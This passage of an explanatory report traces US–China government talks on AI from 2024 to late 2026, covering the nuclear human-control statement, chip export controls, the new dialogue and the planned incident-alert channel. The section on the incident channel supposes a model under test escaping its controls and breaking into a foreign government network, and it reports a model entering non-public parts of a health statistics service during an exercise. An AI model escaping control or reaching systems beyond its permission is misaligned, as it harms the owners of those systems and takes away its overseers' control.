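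The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in any of the three official texts, so readers have to infer it from the surrounding sentences. Journalists made the reference to AI explicit. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) refers to human control "instead of AI", and New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) explained the sentence in much the same way.

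The statement is also narrower than the promise of 2022. An AI system could analyse radar and satellite data and wrongly report an incoming attack, and a president with minutes to decide could order a launch. The Lima wording does not rule this out, because a human would have made the decision. The 2022 text also covers the information that leads to a decision and the steps that carry it out, so it would require human involvement in producing the warning too. The leaders affirmed less than the Los Angeles Times reported when it described Lima as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

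The two sides did not define "human control" or set up a way to check each other's compliance. Verification would be very hard in any case because, as Sullivan pointed out, algorithms are much harder to count than missiles. They also set no specific limits on other military uses of AI, such as autonomous drones or systems that pick targets for conventional weapons.

Sullivan made modest claims for the statement. He told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and later conceded that it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour of doing so. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in this area, and thought they should begin with a simple principle.

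### Whether Geneva led to Lima

Both governments linked the Lima statement to the Geneva talks. The White House presented the leaders' affirmations on AI as "building on" the dialogue and the UN resolutions, and the Chinese spokesperson used a similar phrase. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, treats the Lima statement as the most significant advance to come out of the bilateral discussions, whose results it otherwise calls modest. Nuclear weapons seem to have come up in Geneva, since The Japan Times reported that both delegations wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

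But Sullivan wrote that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation", which would mean that work on it began before the Woodside summit and at least six months before the Geneva talks. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

The regular nuclear channel is not a likely source either. Officials from the two countries held a rare meeting on arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to schedule another and gave no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risk (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). In July 2024 China suspended the talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

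The most likely route to the Lima statement was the channel between Sullivan and Wang. After Woodside, The New York Times reported that Sullivan would keep raising the use of AI in nuclear command with Wang, and the two men met repeatedly over the following year. Neither has described those exchanges in detail, so this remains an inference. The Geneva talks may have helped by showing that both sides shared the concern, but the statement could probably have come about without them.

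Reuters reported at the time, in a story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks. Sullivan would not predict any further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, he said, "No, obviously not." He later recalled that he had urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the AI dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

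## The Trump administration and the new dialogue, January 2025 to December 2026

The two governments held no formal talks on AI in 2025. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that Seth Center had held survived the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's July 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The remaining subject was chips, which Geopolitechs describes as the real centre of US–China negotiations on AI in this period. American export policy changed several times in 2025. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. In May it dropped Biden's plan to limit exports of AI chips to most of the world, and in July it reversed its decision on the H20. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful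 chip.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's account of the meeting listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but neither government announced talks. American debate was still about chips. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, told PBS that day that he hoped Trump would be as "tough-minded" as Biden (Bennett and Till 2025, *Trump should hold the line and block AI chips from Chinese market*).

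### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model highly capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing that May (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). A senior American official said the White House wanted a communication channel for AI like those it had in other areas.

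Only Beijing formally announced the result. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, a decision that Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) also reports. Two months later, Asia Society noted that Washington had still not issued a matching statement.

Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did discuss the idea on television, in remarks that Geopolitechs transcribed. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim was narrower than the Biden administration's in Geneva, and it did not require either country to limit its own government's use of AI.

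Bessent took charge of the talks because they had grown out of the trade negotiations, which he already led. In July Reuters reported that he would meet Chinese officials before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Nothing published since suggests that they agreed on a definition.

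By then the American side had more specific concerns than in 2024. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that Washington feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. It also wanted to raise alleged "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. Four days before the talks, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing risks that the two countries shared (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

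Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI. American officials said more about AI. They proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, and Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The AI discussion left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

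### The "first" dialogue on AI

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism". China National Radio carried the full sentence but left that phrase out of its headline, as did the state broadcaster CCTV. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), in Fortune, likewise reported that the countries had "just held their first AI dialogue".

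The claim is accurate only with the qualification, because China's own foreign ministry had called the Geneva meeting the first session of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The qualified claim does not cover Geneva, because the 2024 talks were not part of the trade mechanism. There is also no sign that Beijing wanted people to forget the earlier meeting. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), an article Tsinghua University had published on 3 September, refers to it.

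The wording suggests that the commerce ministry saw New York as the start of a separate series. In August 2024 Beijing had spoken of a "second round" after Geneva, but it did not use that phrase for New York.

### Two texts and two names

On the morning of 24 September, Trump still expected no moves towards AI guardrails at his summit with Xi. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next night, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version on 26 September.

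*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both passages, which match almost clause by clause. In each, the countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", promise a further exchange and agree to establish a channel for incidents. The two readouts of the Geneva talks had differed even on the subject of the meeting, so the governments evidently negotiated the language this time.

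Washington announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. Trump uses the term for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", as The Korea Times explained in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). The American name therefore does not mean the talks are limited to very advanced systems.

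The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials used "AI" in their announcement of the dialogue and have continued to use it since. Either Xi agreed to less than the White House reported, or the Chinese government does not consider itself bound to use the new term in its own documents.

The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have met only the American timetable. Both versions imply that an exchange had already taken place, most likely the one in New York a few days earlier. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise refers to the "next round" and does not mention Geneva.

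Officials soon emphasized different parts of the agreement. Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue mechanisms well and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In 2024 the United States had accused China of misusing AI, but Wang now presented misuse as a shared problem, also without defining it.

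Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A month later Wang called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The two governments had disagreed in Geneva about the role of the United Nations, and the gap has since widened, because the Biden administration wanted a global consensus on principles and the Trump administration is suspicious of any such effort.

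### What the incident channel is for

The channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an AI system under test in one country escaped its controls and broke into a government network in the other, the victims would see an intrusion from a rival power and might retaliate. The first country could use the channel to tell them early on that nobody had ordered it.

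Something like the first half of this has already happened between friendly countries. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

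In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The Chinese announcement did not mention either topic.

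Neither government has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, how quickly a country must report one, what information it must share, who will staff the channel or what the other side should do after a warning. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the threshold for notice and its form were unclear when the channel was announced, and EconoTimes reported much the same seven weeks later.

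The missing threshold is probably the hardest of these to settle. If it is too high, a government may learn of an incident only after it has begun to respond. If it is too low, officials will have to tell a competitor about weaknesses in their country's most valuable models. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information.

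A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the gaps were due to a lack of time and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account's article, republished by the financial news site Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), proposed starting with shared definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control. It also proposed deadlines for reporting and some consequence for failing to report. These were the account's own suggestions and do not show what Chinese negotiators asked for.

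### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Little information became public in the run-up to November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask "the competent department", Wallstreetcn reported. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, so this is good evidence that another body is in charge of the new talks. Later that month the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

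On 16 November, three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had let them use chips they could not legally import. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, although Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few.

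Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel, military AI or chips. Its emphasis on safety differs from the Chinese account of Woodside, which treated AI almost entirely as a field for cooperation.

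The American account comes mainly from television interviews. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so its wording may not be exact. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders supported safety rules and would work on reasonable ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention any such agreement.

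Trump also told the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he accepted that its harmful aspects needed careful management. He could support a few bilateral safeguards and still oppose an international regulator. But until someone defines the guardrails, the agreement does not require either country to do anything.

Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Under that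 version, an autonomous drone could still choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the operation.

The military agreement is also less well documented than the Lima statement. In 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in nearly the same words. The record for Shenzhen consists of Bessent's recollection and a general remark by Xi about human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

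It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange. The Korea Times had expected it to be, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government afterwards called it the promised exchange, and on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the November session as scheduled. By early December neither government had reported a separate session. They may have met privately or let the deadline pass. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

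### How the new dialogue differs from Geneva

| | Geneva, May 2024 | The 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also leads the trade talks |
| Level | Senior officials below ministerial rank | Treasury secretary and vice-premier |
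| Format | A separate seven-hour meeting on AI | One item within trade talks, with further exchanges promised |
| Agenda | Risk and safety; China added global governance and US restrictions | Risks, benefits and incidents; Washington added model testing and human control |
| Output | Two differing readouts | Closely matching announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel |

The new talks have a better chance of producing decisions because the officials involved rank higher. Bessent and He report to leaders who met three times between May and November 2026, and the two men have other reasons to stay in touch. But the arrangement also ties AI to trade, so the AI talks could easily lapse if the trade truce collapsed.

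Chip controls have caused less visible friction than in 2024. China protested against American restrictions in its Geneva readout but not in its announcement of the new dialogue or its account of Shenzhen, even though Washington had tightened the rules days earlier. He Lifeng can raise chips with Bessent elsewhere in the trade talks, so Beijing may no longer need the AI dialogue for that.

Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed mainly because the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran it did not have enough technical expertise or authority over advanced models. The new arrangement only partly fixes this, because Bessent has authority but a small staff, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. Most of the US government's expertise in testing models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which cannot order a company to delay a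 release. China has a similar problem, since several ministries share responsibility and no body is clearly empowered to assess the most advanced models.

The briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers might be a practical starting point for technical exchanges. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and China's framework on AI safety lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. Cyberattacks are more urgent but harder to discuss, because each country suspects the other of hacking it. MacCarthy and Schonander add other unsettled subjects, including open-source models, which anyone can download, and China's access to American models.

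There is little evidence of direct continuity with Geneva. None of the officials publicly named as taking part in New York (He, Bessent and Greer) appears in the 2024 readouts. Both governments announced in September that they were establishing a dialogue, and neither mentioned resuming one. The Commerce Department's testing centre is a possible link, since it is the renamed AI Safety Institute and Commerce sent officials to Geneva. But it is not known whether the institute was represented there, and the centre does not appear in the published accounts of the New York talks.

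The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that officials were exploring "reviving" talks on an emergency channel, which implies that the Biden administration had discussed one with China. Neither Geneva readout mentions such a proposal, although the American one affirmed the need for open lines of communication. The idea may have come from the earlier talks, but hotlines are a familiar arms control tool, and the Trump administration could easily have arrived at the idea independently.
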